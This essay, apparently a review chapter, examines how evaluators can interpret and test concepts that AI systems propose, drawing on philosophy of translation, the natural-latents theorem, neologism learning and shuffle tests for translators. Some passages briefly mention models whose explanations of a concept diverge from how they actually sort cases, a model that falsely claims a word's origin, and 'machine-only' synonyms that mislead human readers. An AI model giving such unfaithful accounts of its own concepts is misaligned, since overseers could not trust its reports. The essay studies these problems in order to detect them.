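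Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien conceptual scheme that fit the evidence would be largely true but untranslatable. We explain truth in a particular language with statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." When the quoted sentence is foreign, the words after "if and only if" have to translate it. Davidson concludes that we don't understand what it is for sentences in a language to be true apart from translating them, so we can't use "true but untranslatable" to identify an alien scheme.

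Davidson also considers whether we could translate a language through an intermediary. We might translate Saturnian into English, and a Saturnian might translate Plutonian into Saturnian, even though nobody could translate Plutonian directly into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating at all. The same question arises when one AI model is used to explain a second model's concept. The explanation may be useful, but the evaluator still has to test it against the cases that the second model sorted.

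Partial failures of translation are easier to make sense of, because the parts we can translate provide a background. Even then, Davidson argues, no evidence can force us to say that a disagreement is about concepts rather than beliefs. But he doesn't conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, because if it makes no sense to say that schemes are different, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

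The step from truth to translation is the most doubtful part of the argument. We might have good evidence that a system gets things right without being able to translate it. For example, a model's unnamed variable might predict which bridges will need repairs, and an engineer could confirm the predictions without knowing what the variable represents. Davidson could correctly reply that an unnamed variable isn't a language, but then his argument doesn't rule out useful variables that nobody can interpret.

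### Kuhn on learning and translating

In 1962, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend claimed that scientific terms often change their meaning when theories change. As Kuhn recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), they thought that some of the old theory's terms then could not be defined in the new theory's words, and vice versa. Davidson objected that Kuhn himself explains old theories very well in modern English. Kuhn rejected the assumption behind this objection, that anyone who can understand a language can also translate it.

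In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) says that historians understand old scientific texts by learning their terms, and that learning a language produces "bilinguals, not translators". He borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "The cat sat on the mat" is true. A French speaker can still learn to use "mat" correctly.

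Kuhn explains many of these failures with a rule that no two kind terms may overlap unless one kind includes the other. No dog is also a cat, and zoologists had to redesign part of their classification when they came across the duck-billed platypus. Ptolemy's "planet" breaks the rule if we add it to our own vocabulary, because it covers some of the same bodies as our word but leaves out the Earth and includes the Sun. We can learn the old word, but we have to remember which meaning we are using.

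When a text seems like nonsense, the reader may be using the wrong concept. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn observes that Aristotle's physics puzzles people who take "motion" to mean a change of position. Aristotle's word covers every change with a beginning and an end, such as a sick person's recovery. Kuhn thinks that often no translation fits everything a speaker might say, whereas Quine thought that many would.

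Kuhn later limits his claim to particular areas of vocabulary, and neither he nor Davidson describes a language that is completely closed to outsiders, so their views are closer than they may seem. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* adds that people may be able to compare the content of two theories even if they can't translate one into the other. So an evaluator who learns an AI system's term from examples but can't find a neat English equivalent can keep the term, teach it to colleagues in the same way, and still compare its results with those of an existing concept.

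### Grandy's principle of humanity

Richard Grandy proposed a different correction to the principle of charity in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under his principle of humanity, interpreters should look for connections between the speaker's beliefs, desires and the world that are as similar as possible to their own. They ask what a reasonable person in the speaker's position would think, rather than interpreting the speaker as right as often as possible.

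In Grandy's example, someone arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man in sight with a martini glass is drinking water, and he isn't a philosopher. Out of sight, a philosopher is drinking a real martini. The guest has never seen the philosopher, so it is much more natural to think the guest made an ordinary mistake about the man drinking water, even though the remark would be true if it were about the philosopher.

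The principle of humanity is often a better guide than the principle of charity because it takes account of what the speaker could know. Its weakness is the assumption that the speaker thinks as we do, which is reasonable for another person but less obviously so for a neural network.

### Eklund's alien languages

The philosopher Matti Eklund takes the possibility of deeply unfamiliar languages more seriously than Davidson does. In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, he imagines an explorer who returns from a distant planet where the people have successful science and technology. Their words don't belong to any of our linguistic categories, such as names or predicates. The explorer learned the language by living there but can't translate it. This is Kuhn's point in a more extreme form, and their technology is the kind of evidence of success that Davidson's argument leaves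 out.

Drawing on work by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* distinguishes several ways an AI system's language might be unusual. It might have predicates that group things oddly, as Goodman's "grue" does. It might have words that are neither names nor predicates, or use something other than sentences that are true or false. Eklund doesn't count odd predicates as alien, because they still work like our own. The concepts that AI systems have proposed so far seem to be predicates of this kind, which an evaluator can test by asking which cases they apply to.

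In *Alien Structure*, Eklund mainly argues that there is no good reason why every possible language should resemble ours. According to Mahant's (2025) review, the book also addresses the objection that an apparently alien language is just a familiar one in disguise. Mahant adds that if a strange sentence can have a familiar meaning, an ordinary English sentence might have an alien one, and we would need some way to tell. Eklund raises this possibility for AI output, because deep learning may not process language as people do, but says it is unclear how plausible this is. The possibility still gives evaluators a reason to check how a system applies even familiar words.

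Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that we can always borrow an alien term. If angels use the word "flurg", we can stipulate that our word F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had already objected that F might refer to the same thing without representing it in the same way. Richardson thinks the real difference is in understanding. We may know *that* a word refers to a certain thing without being able to have the thought its original users have. An evaluator can similarly call an unnamed variable "V7" and report what it predicts. This is a sensible way to keep track of the variable, but it doesn't yet explain what the variable means.

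### What carries over to an AI proposer

Quine's method needs a shared environment, since the linguist and the speaker must both see the rabbit. A language model usually gets a description of a rabbit instead, so its answer may depend on details of the wording that no observer of the scene would notice. A clustering program's environment is the columns in its data. If a program that groups patients never received their ages, it is unfair to interpret its groups as claims about childhood illness. The evaluator should work from the same inputs the AI system received.

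The method doesn't require the speaker to have beliefs. Quine needs only stable responses, and a program gives one when it puts a patient in group 4. His proxy functions also apply, because they depend only on the pattern of answers. Davidson's principle of charity and Grandy's principle of humanity do assume a speaker with beliefs, and Grandy's also assumes desires. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have either. A clustering program almost certainly has neither, so it can't hold a false belief, as a friend can about a mast.

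A similar difficulty remains even if a program has no beliefs, because noise in the data can take the place of false belief. When the program puts an unexpected patient in a group, the blood test may have been faulty, or the group's boundary may differ from the one the evaluator had in mind. Evaluators are likely to blame noise if they want the group to match a diagnosis they already know.

Too much charity can hide what is new in a concept. For example, someone could interpret "mode-conditioned compliance", which Wang and Buehler's system proposed for proteins, as ordinary compliance and dismiss every difference as an error. That interpretation would be right in many cases, but it would leave out the only new part, which is about slow vibrations. An evaluator with too little charity treats the first few surprising answers as proof that the concept is nonsense, much like readers of Aristotle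 who gave up at "motion".

It helps to be charitable about the facts of each case and less charitable about how to group the cases. The evaluator and the proposer should agree that a patient has a fever and a low platelet count, because otherwise they have nothing in common to discuss. But they may disagree about which patients belong together, since a new concept is supposed to change that. The principle of humanity, which is useful even for a machine, adds that an evaluator should dismiss an answer as a mistake only if they can say what in the inputs or the training would have led to it.

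The evaluator of a language model also has some advantages over Quine's linguist. The evaluator shares most of a vocabulary with the model and can repeat a question in a new session, where the model has no record of its first answer. Researchers can also examine what happens inside the network. But models often go along with whatever a question suggests, and Quine warned that a linguist who supplies the sentences may influence the answers. A model's explanation of its concept may also fail to match how it sorts cases. When the two conflict, the sorting is better evidence of what the concept is, and the conflict is worth recording.

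### A procedure with rival interpretations

These arguments suggest a fairly simple procedure:

1. **Collect cases.** The evaluator gathers clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases. Kuhn notes that students who learn a term such as "force" need several different examples, often along with similar situations to which it doesn't apply.
2. **Write at least two interpretations.** One should be the closest familiar concept. Another should treat the proposer's most surprising answers as correct. Each has to be definite enough to give an answer about a new case before the proposer does.
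3. **Find cases on which they disagree.** If no real case will do, the evaluator can invent one. Quine discussed an old American coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" apply to the same real coins, but a trick coin with the head and no buffalo could separate them.
4. **Ask the proposer.** The questions shouldn't reveal the interpretations. It is worth asking each one several times, with different wording and in separate sessions. With a clustering program or an unnamed variable, the evaluator enters the new case and reads off the group or the score.
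5. **Revise or stop.** If every interpretation fails, the evaluator writes a new one. If several survive, the evaluator looks for another case that separates them, and stops when they no longer disagree about anything that matters for the stated purpose.

The second step matters most, because people who test only one interpretation tend to choose cases that fit it. Researchers have begun running related experiments on words that language models coin for themselves.

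### An example with stranded food

Suppose a language model reads a year of diaries in which families list the food they throw away. It reports that "stranded" food is especially likely to be thrown away. When the evaluator asks for a definition, the model defines stranded food as food that has lost its place in the household's plans, which is too vague to be very useful.

The evaluator writes two interpretations. The first, "surplus", is the familiar idea of what is left of a pack or dish after people have used all they wanted. The second, "missing partner", is food that nobody will use because something that goes with it is missing. The cases and answers below are invented.

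| Case | Surplus | Missing partner | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hot-dog buns after the sausages have run out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half a jar of pizza sauce, with no pizza bases left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomorrow's unopened yoghurt | No | No | No |
| A full bowl of apples that the children like | No | No | No |
| Half a bunch of parsley left over from a soup, which would go with several planned meals | Yes | No | No |
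| The last third of a birthday cake | Yes | No | No |
| An unopened jar of tartare sauce after the fish went off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Half a packet of crackers after the cheese has run out, in a family that sometimes eats them plain | Yes | Unclear | Varies with the wording |

Both interpretations fit the first four cases, and another thousand cases like them wouldn't help us choose between them. A charitable evaluator could stop there and report that the model had rediscovered surplus food. The interpretations predict different answers for the next three cases, and only "missing partner" is correct each time. The model's answers about the crackers are inconsistent, but this doesn't count against "missing partner", because the crackers are a borderline case under that interpretation too.

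An evaluator who had written down only "surplus" might have dismissed the parsley, the cake and the tartare sauce as mistakes. The rule about errors makes them harder to dismiss. The diary clearly describes the jar of sauce as unopened, so nothing in the model's inputs suggested that someone had used part of it.

A third interpretation also fits the first seven cases. "Stranded" might mean food bought for a particular meal that the family can no longer make. Breakfast cereal in a house without milk would test this interpretation against "missing partner", because most families buy cereal for every morning rather than for one meal. If the model classifies the cereal as stranded, "missing partner" still fits and the third interpretation does not.

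The evaluator should also ask whether the four buns count as one piece of stranded food or four, because the answer changes how much stranded food a household appears to waste. Quine's linguist would have needed to ask the same kind of question about "gavagai".

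## When old and new concepts can be translated into each other

Testing interpretations on case after case, as with the stranded food, can show that a translation works, but not in advance that one must exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem that can show this for some concepts. It is about latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain how its observations are related. For two models that make the same predictions, the theorem gives the conditions under which anyone who knows one model's latent variable can work out the other's.

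### Two explanations of the same data

Suppose the gas in a sealed container has settled to an even temperature. Let *X*₁ be a list of the positions and speeds of all the molecules in one small region, and let *X*₂ be the same list for a region some distance away. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probability to every possible pair of lists. Alice explains the lists with a latent variable *A*, and Bob explains them with a latent variable *B*, which may be quite different from *A*.

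The lists are related, because fast molecules in one region make fast molecules in the other more likely. A variable mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it accounts for the whole of this relation. Anyone who knows its value then learns nothing more about one list by reading the other. In symbols, *A* mediates if

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*).

Temperature is a mediator here. The theorem assumes that *A* and *B* both are.

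A variable is redundant if each list alone is enough to work out its value. Temperature is also redundant, or very nearly, because both regions give almost exactly the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. Whether the gas is above 20°C is redundant, but it isn't a mediator, because one list still shows how far above 20°C the other region is likely to be. The list *X*₁ is a mediator, because someone who already knows it learns nothing by reading it again, but it isn't redundant, because nobody can work it out from *X*₂. Mediation sets a minimum on how much information a variable contains and redundancy sets a maximum, so a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable.

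### Why a mediator fixes every redundant variable

The theorem rests on a simpler result. If *B* mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and *R* is redundant, then anyone who knows the value of *B* can work out the value of *R*.

To see why, suppose it didn't. For some value of *B*, *R* would still have at least two possible values, say "hot" with a probability of 70% and "cold" with a probability of 30%. Since *R* is redundant, we can work it out from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, and the two answers always match. But the two lists are independent once we know *B*, so the two answers would disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. Since they never disagree, *R* can have only one possible value once we know *B*.

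Now suppose Alice's variable *A* is a natural latent. Because *A* is redundant and Bob's variable *B* is a mediator, *B* determines *A*. This is true whichever mediator Bob uses.

The theorem also has an "only if" half, which states that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. She needs a variable that Bob can work out from any mediator he might choose. Since he might choose *X*₁ or *X*₂, he must be able to work it out from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

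This half of the theorem is less restrictive in practice because it depends on Bob being free to choose an absurd explanation. Few people would explain the state of a gas by listing every molecule in one corner. If Bob's concepts are more sensible, he may be able to translate Alice's variable even though it isn't a natural latent. When an evaluator finds that a variable fails the conditions, a translation is no longer guaranteed but may still exist.

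### An example with two thousand coin flips

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors. Wentworth and Lorell express these errors in bits of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy before someone sees it and none afterward.

In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and writes down the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

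The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, meaning that if Carol knew it, she could learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. After seeing only the second batch, Carol has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only when the bias is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. About 6% of the coins fall in that range, and the uncertainty there is at most one bit.

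According to the theorem, the bias fixes the median to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

This is an upper limit. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, and a more careful proof lowers the limit to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

Knowing the median doesn't reveal the bias in return, since a coin that lands mostly heads could have a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. The median isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. If the first batch contains 900 heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, but she couldn't predict that from "mostly heads" alone.

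The theorem also works with more than two parts, but the errors add up. Wentworth and Lorell advise against treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observations. Splitting the rolls into two groups of 500 should give a much tighter limit.

### Whose concept fixes whose

It is easy to read the guarantee backwards. The table shows what follows when both the proposer's variable and the evaluator's variable are mediators.

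| Which variable is a natural latent? | What follows |
|---|---|
| Only the proposer's | The evaluator's variable fixes the proposer's |
| Only the evaluator's | The proposer's variable fixes the evaluator's |
| Both | Each fixes the other |
| Neither | There is no guarantee in either direction |

Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are a patient's blood results on Monday and Tuesday. A doctor explains them by whether the patient has a certain infection, and an AI model explains them with an unnamed variable, V7. If the infection is a natural latent, anyone who knows the value of V7 can work out whether the patient is infected. This is reassuring because the model has kept a familiar concept. But V7 may also contain much more information, which the doctor may not be able to work out.

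To get the guarantee the doctor needs, an evaluator has to check V7 itself, which they can do before they know what it means. To test for redundancy, they can estimate V7 from Monday's results alone and from Tuesday's alone, and see whether each estimate matches the real value. To test for mediation, they can take patients with the same value of V7 and see whether Monday's results still help to predict Tuesday's.

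The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It doesn't specify the translation, and Wentworth and Lorell say the agents would still have to do the hard work of matching words to variables. It also doesn't settle Quine's question about reference, because his proxy functions don't affect any of the information the theorem is about.

### Can a translatable concept be new?

If the evaluator's variable determines the proposer's, the proposer's concept contains no information that the evaluator lacks, so it may seem that the concept can't offer anything new.

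But someone can have the information without having the concept. A person with a complete list of the molecules in a gas could calculate its temperature, but might never think to. The theorem allows the evaluator's variable to be as unwieldy as that list, and the translation to be a long calculation. A proposed concept can therefore be new to the evaluator in the way temperature would be new to that person. It picks out the small part of what the evaluator already knows that connects one part of the data with another.

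A concept can contain new information only if one of the theorem's assumptions is false. The evaluator's own concepts may not be mediators. For example, Monday's platelet counts might still help to predict Tuesday's among patients with the same diagnosis, which would mean that the diagnosis leaves out information that V7 might contain. Or the model might predict better than the doctor, in which case the two don't agree about the data. An AI system's concept would be most valuable in these cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can be translated into the evaluator's concepts.

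The evaluator can partly avoid this because Alice and Bob have to agree only about *X*₁ and *X*₂. If a doctor comes to trust the model's predictions about platelet counts, and finds some variable that fully explains them, the guarantee applies to that part of the subject.

### When there is no natural latent

Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way, because a variable can be a natural latent for one division but not for another. Two regions of gas that almost touch have more in common than their temperature, because molecules pass between them and collide. Temperature mediates between the regions only if they are far enough apart.

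Some data has no natural latent. An exact one requires a feature that both parts of the data always share and that makes them independent once we know it. The heights of mothers and their adult daughters have no such feature. Tall mothers tend to have tall daughters, but we can't infer anything about a daughter's height with certainty from her mother's, not even whether it is above average.

Some variables come close to being redundant. A reader of the August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* ("∃" means "there exists") gave the example of a foggy mirror and goose pimples, which both depend on the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the mirror from the goose pimples, and someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples. But no one can tell the exact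 temperature from either one, so the temperature isn't redundant. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent and the stricter kind a deterministic natural latent.

Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones, but they give weaker guarantees. The post contained a proof that wherever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one does too, at least approximately. In this example, the deterministic latent would be something like whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror, provided that goose pimples appear in about the same range. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* acknowledges a flaw in the proof, and a new proof replaced it in August 2026. An evaluator who finds a stochastic latent therefore has good reason to look for a simpler, deterministic one.

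Wentworth and Lorell did not test the theorem on concepts from a real AI system, but they mention signs that different minds often arrive at similar concepts. For instance, babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already picked out most of the things a word might mean. This makes it plausible that natural latents are common, but it doesn't show that any particular proposed concept is one.

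### Finding the closest translation

An earlier method searches for the best available translation, even if it is inexact. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that replaces its ontology while its goals are still in the old terms. For example, an agent might learn to control temperature by thinking about the movement of atoms, then switch to a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

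In this method, an ontology consists of a finite set of states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation the agent could make in each state. A computer searches for two maps, one in each direction, that allow either ontology to be used in place of the other. To test a pair of maps, it translates a state into the other ontology, predicts the effect of an action in that ontology, and translates the result back. The best pair is the one whose translated predictions differ least from those made directly in the original ontology.

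De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The best maps matched the ends with the ends, and matched the new central position with either of the two old middle ones with about equal probability. The agent kept its goal, since only the right-hand end had value in the new ontology.

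When translated into the new ontology and back, each of the old middle positions returned to itself about 85% of the time. The new central position returned to itself only 28% of the time when translated into the old ontology and back. The old ontology had no separate place for it, so a poor round trip can help an evaluator locate what a new ontology has added. But the corridor is a toy example, and de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies.

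### Measuring what a new vocabulary adds

Wang and Buehler, whose system proposed "mode-conditioned compliance", developed a framework for measuring such additions directly. They describe a vocabulary as a schema, which lists types of item and the operations that turn one type into another. When a system adopts a new schema, the left Kan extension, a construction from category theory, carries the old items over with as little reinterpretation as possible. Anything else in the collection under the new schema was added by the change.

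They applied this afterwards to the system's work on proteins, which used real measurements of flexibility. Mode-conditioned compliance is the product of two quantities, each a simple transformation of something in the old schema. The result counts as new under the framework because only the new schema allowed the system to multiply them. Yet anyone who has the old quantities can calculate it. The concept is therefore both new and fully translatable, much as temperature is for someone who has only a list of molecules.

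How much a concept adds depends on what the researchers put in the old schema. If they had included multiplication, this concept would have needed no new operation. In their other example, a computer model of a fibre network, the additions included a description of the fibres' directions and the records of the tests that description had passed. The number of additions is therefore a poor measure of how much new thinking took place. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* argues more generally that category theory is good at relating different representations but needs further assumptions to deal with similarity, uncertainty or a concept's connection to the world.

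### Deciding whether an old theory needs new concepts

In *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, Olivieri and Hernández (2026) tested a way to tell whether a theory needs new concepts or only an adjustment. Their method uses ideas from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local descriptions fit together into a whole.

One of their cases concerns adding velocities. If someone walks at 5 km/h along a train that is moving at 100 km/h, the everyday rule puts their speed over the ground at 105 km/h. Close to the speed of light this rule fails, and physicists need Einstein's version. The researchers fit each candidate rule once to data from low speeds and once to data from high speeds, and then check whether the two fits agree at the speeds in between. Each candidate gets an obstruction score, which rises if:

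- it fits the data badly
- its two fits disagree
- it breaks a known constraint
- it fails to reproduce the old rule at low speeds
- it changes the theory more than other candidates do.

The candidate with the lowest score wins. Here, the everyday rule scored 3.87, a version with a mathematical patch scored 0.77 and Einstein's rule scored 0.40.

The test included 30 cases from six areas of physics. The method picked the intended candidate in 27 of them and was right about whether the theory needed new concepts in all 30. Choosing the candidate that best fitted the new data also picked the intended one in 27 cases, but was right about the need for new concepts in only 27. A simpler score that used only the fit to the data and the agreement between the two fits did as well as the method's full score.

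These cases are based on real physics, but the researchers already knew the answers when they built them. They also supplied the candidates and decided how much to penalize each change. An evaluator judging a new proposal would have to make the same choices without knowing which theory is right.

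## Testing a translation without a reference translation

The theorem about natural latents can't show whether a particular translation is right. A new concept also has no reference translation, meaning one that a competent translator has already made. An evaluator can still replace the concept with its translation and check whether a model behaves as before, or translate a series of passages and check whether they make sense together.

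### Teaching a language model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the first idea on words they had made up. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and initially gave it the embedding of an ordinary word such as "single". They then adjusted only the new word's embedding until requests containing the word produced the answers they wanted. They call this method neologism learning.

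To teach a word for one-sentence answers, for example, they took 700 questions and added "Give me a … answer" to each, with the new word in the gap. They paired the questions with one-sentence answers and, without giving Gemma a definition of the word, adjusted the word's embedding to make these answers more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to Gemma's usual answers.

They taught Gemma words for seven concepts in this way and tested them on 100 other questions. Their measure was the share of the gap that each word closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers:

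gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2, so a word that reduced the average to 22 would close half the gap. The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Six of the seven closed at least 95%, and the word for long answers closed only 36%.

The words worked less well in unfamiliar sentences. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Hewitt and colleagues trained them only in direct requests. In further tests of five of the words, the average fell from 101% with the original request to 75% across several wordings, and to 52% when a request contained two new words. Longer training with more varied requests raised the 75% to 96% and the 52% to 76%.

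### Putting the description in the word's place

The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. They asked for synonyms and used a questionnaire with twelve prompts, such as a request to describe answers of this kind. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into one long instruction.

The paper's plug-in evaluation tests a synonym or an instruction by using it in place of the new word and measuring Gemma's answers again. If the description captures what the word does, it should close about as much of the gap as the word did. Scores above 100% mean that the answers went further than the training answers did.

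| Type of answer | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" as often as possible | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refuses to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Gemma correctly used the word for using "like", which the researchers call "use-like", but gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as synonyms. These have nothing to do with saying "like", but they are close to "single", whose embedding the researchers had started from. The long description also asked for a "solitary" tone, but it mentioned fillers such as "like", which may be why it closed 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini added the mention of fillers because Gemma said "like" so often in its replies to the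 questionnaire, which would mean that Gemma demonstrated the concept but did not describe it.

The description that scored 127% for wrong answers was poor. The training answers were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. The description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. Such a reply is not a correct answer, so it can score well for wrongness, but it would be useless to someone who wanted plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz. An evaluator could have noticed the difference by also measuring how many answers were complete sentences.

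A description can match a word on every measure and still differ from it in meaning, just as "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" differ in meaning but apply to the same real coins. Passing the test therefore shows only that the word and its description agree on the requests and measures tested.

The researchers knew what each word was supposed to do, so they knew what to measure. An evaluator of a new concept can compare how the model sorts individual cases when given the word and when given its description. For the "stranded" food in the family diaries, the evaluator would start a new session and replace "stranded" with "food that nobody will use because something that goes with it is missing". If the model picks out the same jars and packets as before, the description passes.

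### Words that work on models but not on people

Before the main experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers. Gemma falsely said that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and it listed "lack" as one of the synonyms. When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" after their questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu, for example, ended with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

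Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as the new word but seems to people unrelated to it. They relied on their own sense of English to judge that the two words seem unrelated. Both models come from Google, so the result doesn't show that other companies' models would respond the same way.

An odd request might also shorten the answer whatever the word is. "Lack" closed about 65% of the gap, and "text", another of Gemma's suggestions, closed 60%. Oddness can't be the whole explanation, because "record" had no effect. But an evaluator who finds a strange synonym should also test some randomly chosen words.

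A model usually carries out the plug-in test, so a description that contains a machine-only synonym can pass and still mislead a human reader, who is unlikely to guess that "lack" is a request for brevity. Somebody also has to check that people can use the description, which involves teaching them the concept.

### The shuffle test

Suppose two AI agents run a warehouse and exchange messages in a code of their own. A translator for the code gives these translations of three messages: "Dock 3 is blocked." "Then send the truck to dock 5." "It has just arrived there." The translations make sense in this order and much less in any other. If the translator were making them up one at a time, the original order would make no more sense than the others.

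Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, turned this idea into a test. All three belong to Project CETI, which hopes to translate sperm whale sounds. They divide a text or conversation into segments and translate each one separately. A language model then compares the translated segments in their original order with a shuffled version and chooses the order that reads more naturally. They repeat this for ten random shuffles and make each comparison twice, swapping which version comes first, in case the model tends to choose the first one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

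The segments have to be translated separately because a translator that sees the whole text can make up a coherent story. The researchers gave three OpenAI models an article in Santali, a language of eastern India. GPT-3.5 produced an essay on wild animals, GPT-4 wrote about a religious tradition, and GPT-5 described a disused railway in the city of Patna. Only GPT-5 got the subject right, but a reader who didn't know Santali couldn't tell which model was right. When GPT-3.5 had to translate one paragraph at a time, it wrote about forest fires, a rebellion against the British, inequality, a council of elders, a thirsty crow and a man who meets a tiger, which don't make a coherent article in any order.

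Checking whether the test agrees with ordinary evaluation requires languages that have reference translations. The researchers had fifteen OpenAI models translate 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little online text, such as Lao and Yakut. GPT-5 judged the shuffles, and GPT-4 separately compared each translation with the English version of the article. The table shows the correlation between the two scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The bottom rows are for ten languages that GPT-5 invented, including one for a species whose limbs can vote to change a sentence's author midway.

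| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Individual Wikipedia translations | 0.54 |
| Averages for each translator, Wikipedia | 0.96 |
| Averages for each language, Wikipedia | 0.86 |
| Averages for each translator, invented languages | 0.78 |
| Averages for each language, invented languages | 0.94 |

The averages are impressive, but the 0.54 is more relevant to an evaluator who has only one translation. The researchers suggest that averaging removes noise, which arises partly because the English articles aren't exact translations of the others. The test is therefore better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. In the experiment with invented languages, GPT-5 wrote the texts, translated them and judged the shuffles, so that result is less independent than the one from Wikipedia.

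A good translation can fail the test if the order of the original doesn't matter. The researchers imagine cows that keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" Even a perfect translation of these calls would score about 0.5. A bad translation can also pass, since a translator that understood only numbers could get a perfect score if every segment began with a number.

More often, a translation that passes is partly wrong. GPT-5's separate translations of the railway article mostly fit together, but in one, a railway minister builds two new roads because of "the Naga movement". In the English article, he revived the railway line because of its historical importance. A high score is good evidence that the translator has picked up something about how the segments connect, but it doesn't show that each statement is correct.

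Other researchers think tests without interaction are not enough. Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University want controlled experiments that measure how an animal responds, according to Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*. Paradise and colleagues object that playing sounds to animals can harm them. In one experiment they cite, sperm whales broke off their dives when they heard killer whales. This objection applies much less to an AI system, which an evaluator can usually question as often as needed. The shuffle test is most useful when only a record remains, as with old messages between agents that nobody can run any more.

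### Why coherence is evidence of accuracy

If the warehouse translator confuses "truck" with "forklift" every time, the three messages still make sense. The mistake becomes noticeable only in a later message, when the translation has the forklift delayed on the motorway and returning from a city 300 kilometres away. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) describes such a translator as eventually getting caught in a "web of deceit". Each new passage is another chance for the wrong meaning to produce an implausible translation.

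Unsupervised translation means learning to translate without any examples of the same text in both languages. In the theory, a computer considers many possible translators and chooses the one whose output is most plausible overall. A language model can estimate that plausibility. For example, GPT-3 rated a calf nursing from its mother as over 1,000 times more likely than one nursing from its father.

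Goldwasser and colleagues define the correct translation as the one an imagined mermaid, fluent in both English and whale, would give. Their theory assumes that one of the possible translators agrees with her. Quine's arguments about the indeterminacy of translation give reason to doubt this.

They prove limits on the error in two simplified models of language. In one, each sentence states a relation between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". With high probability, the chosen translator's error rate is at most a constant times

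log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

Here *n* is the number of things in the target language, *r* is the number in the source language, and *m* is the number of source sentences available. Each thing has *d* relations on average. The agreement between the two languages about which relations hold is *α*, which is 1 if they agree completely and close to 0 if they hardly agree.

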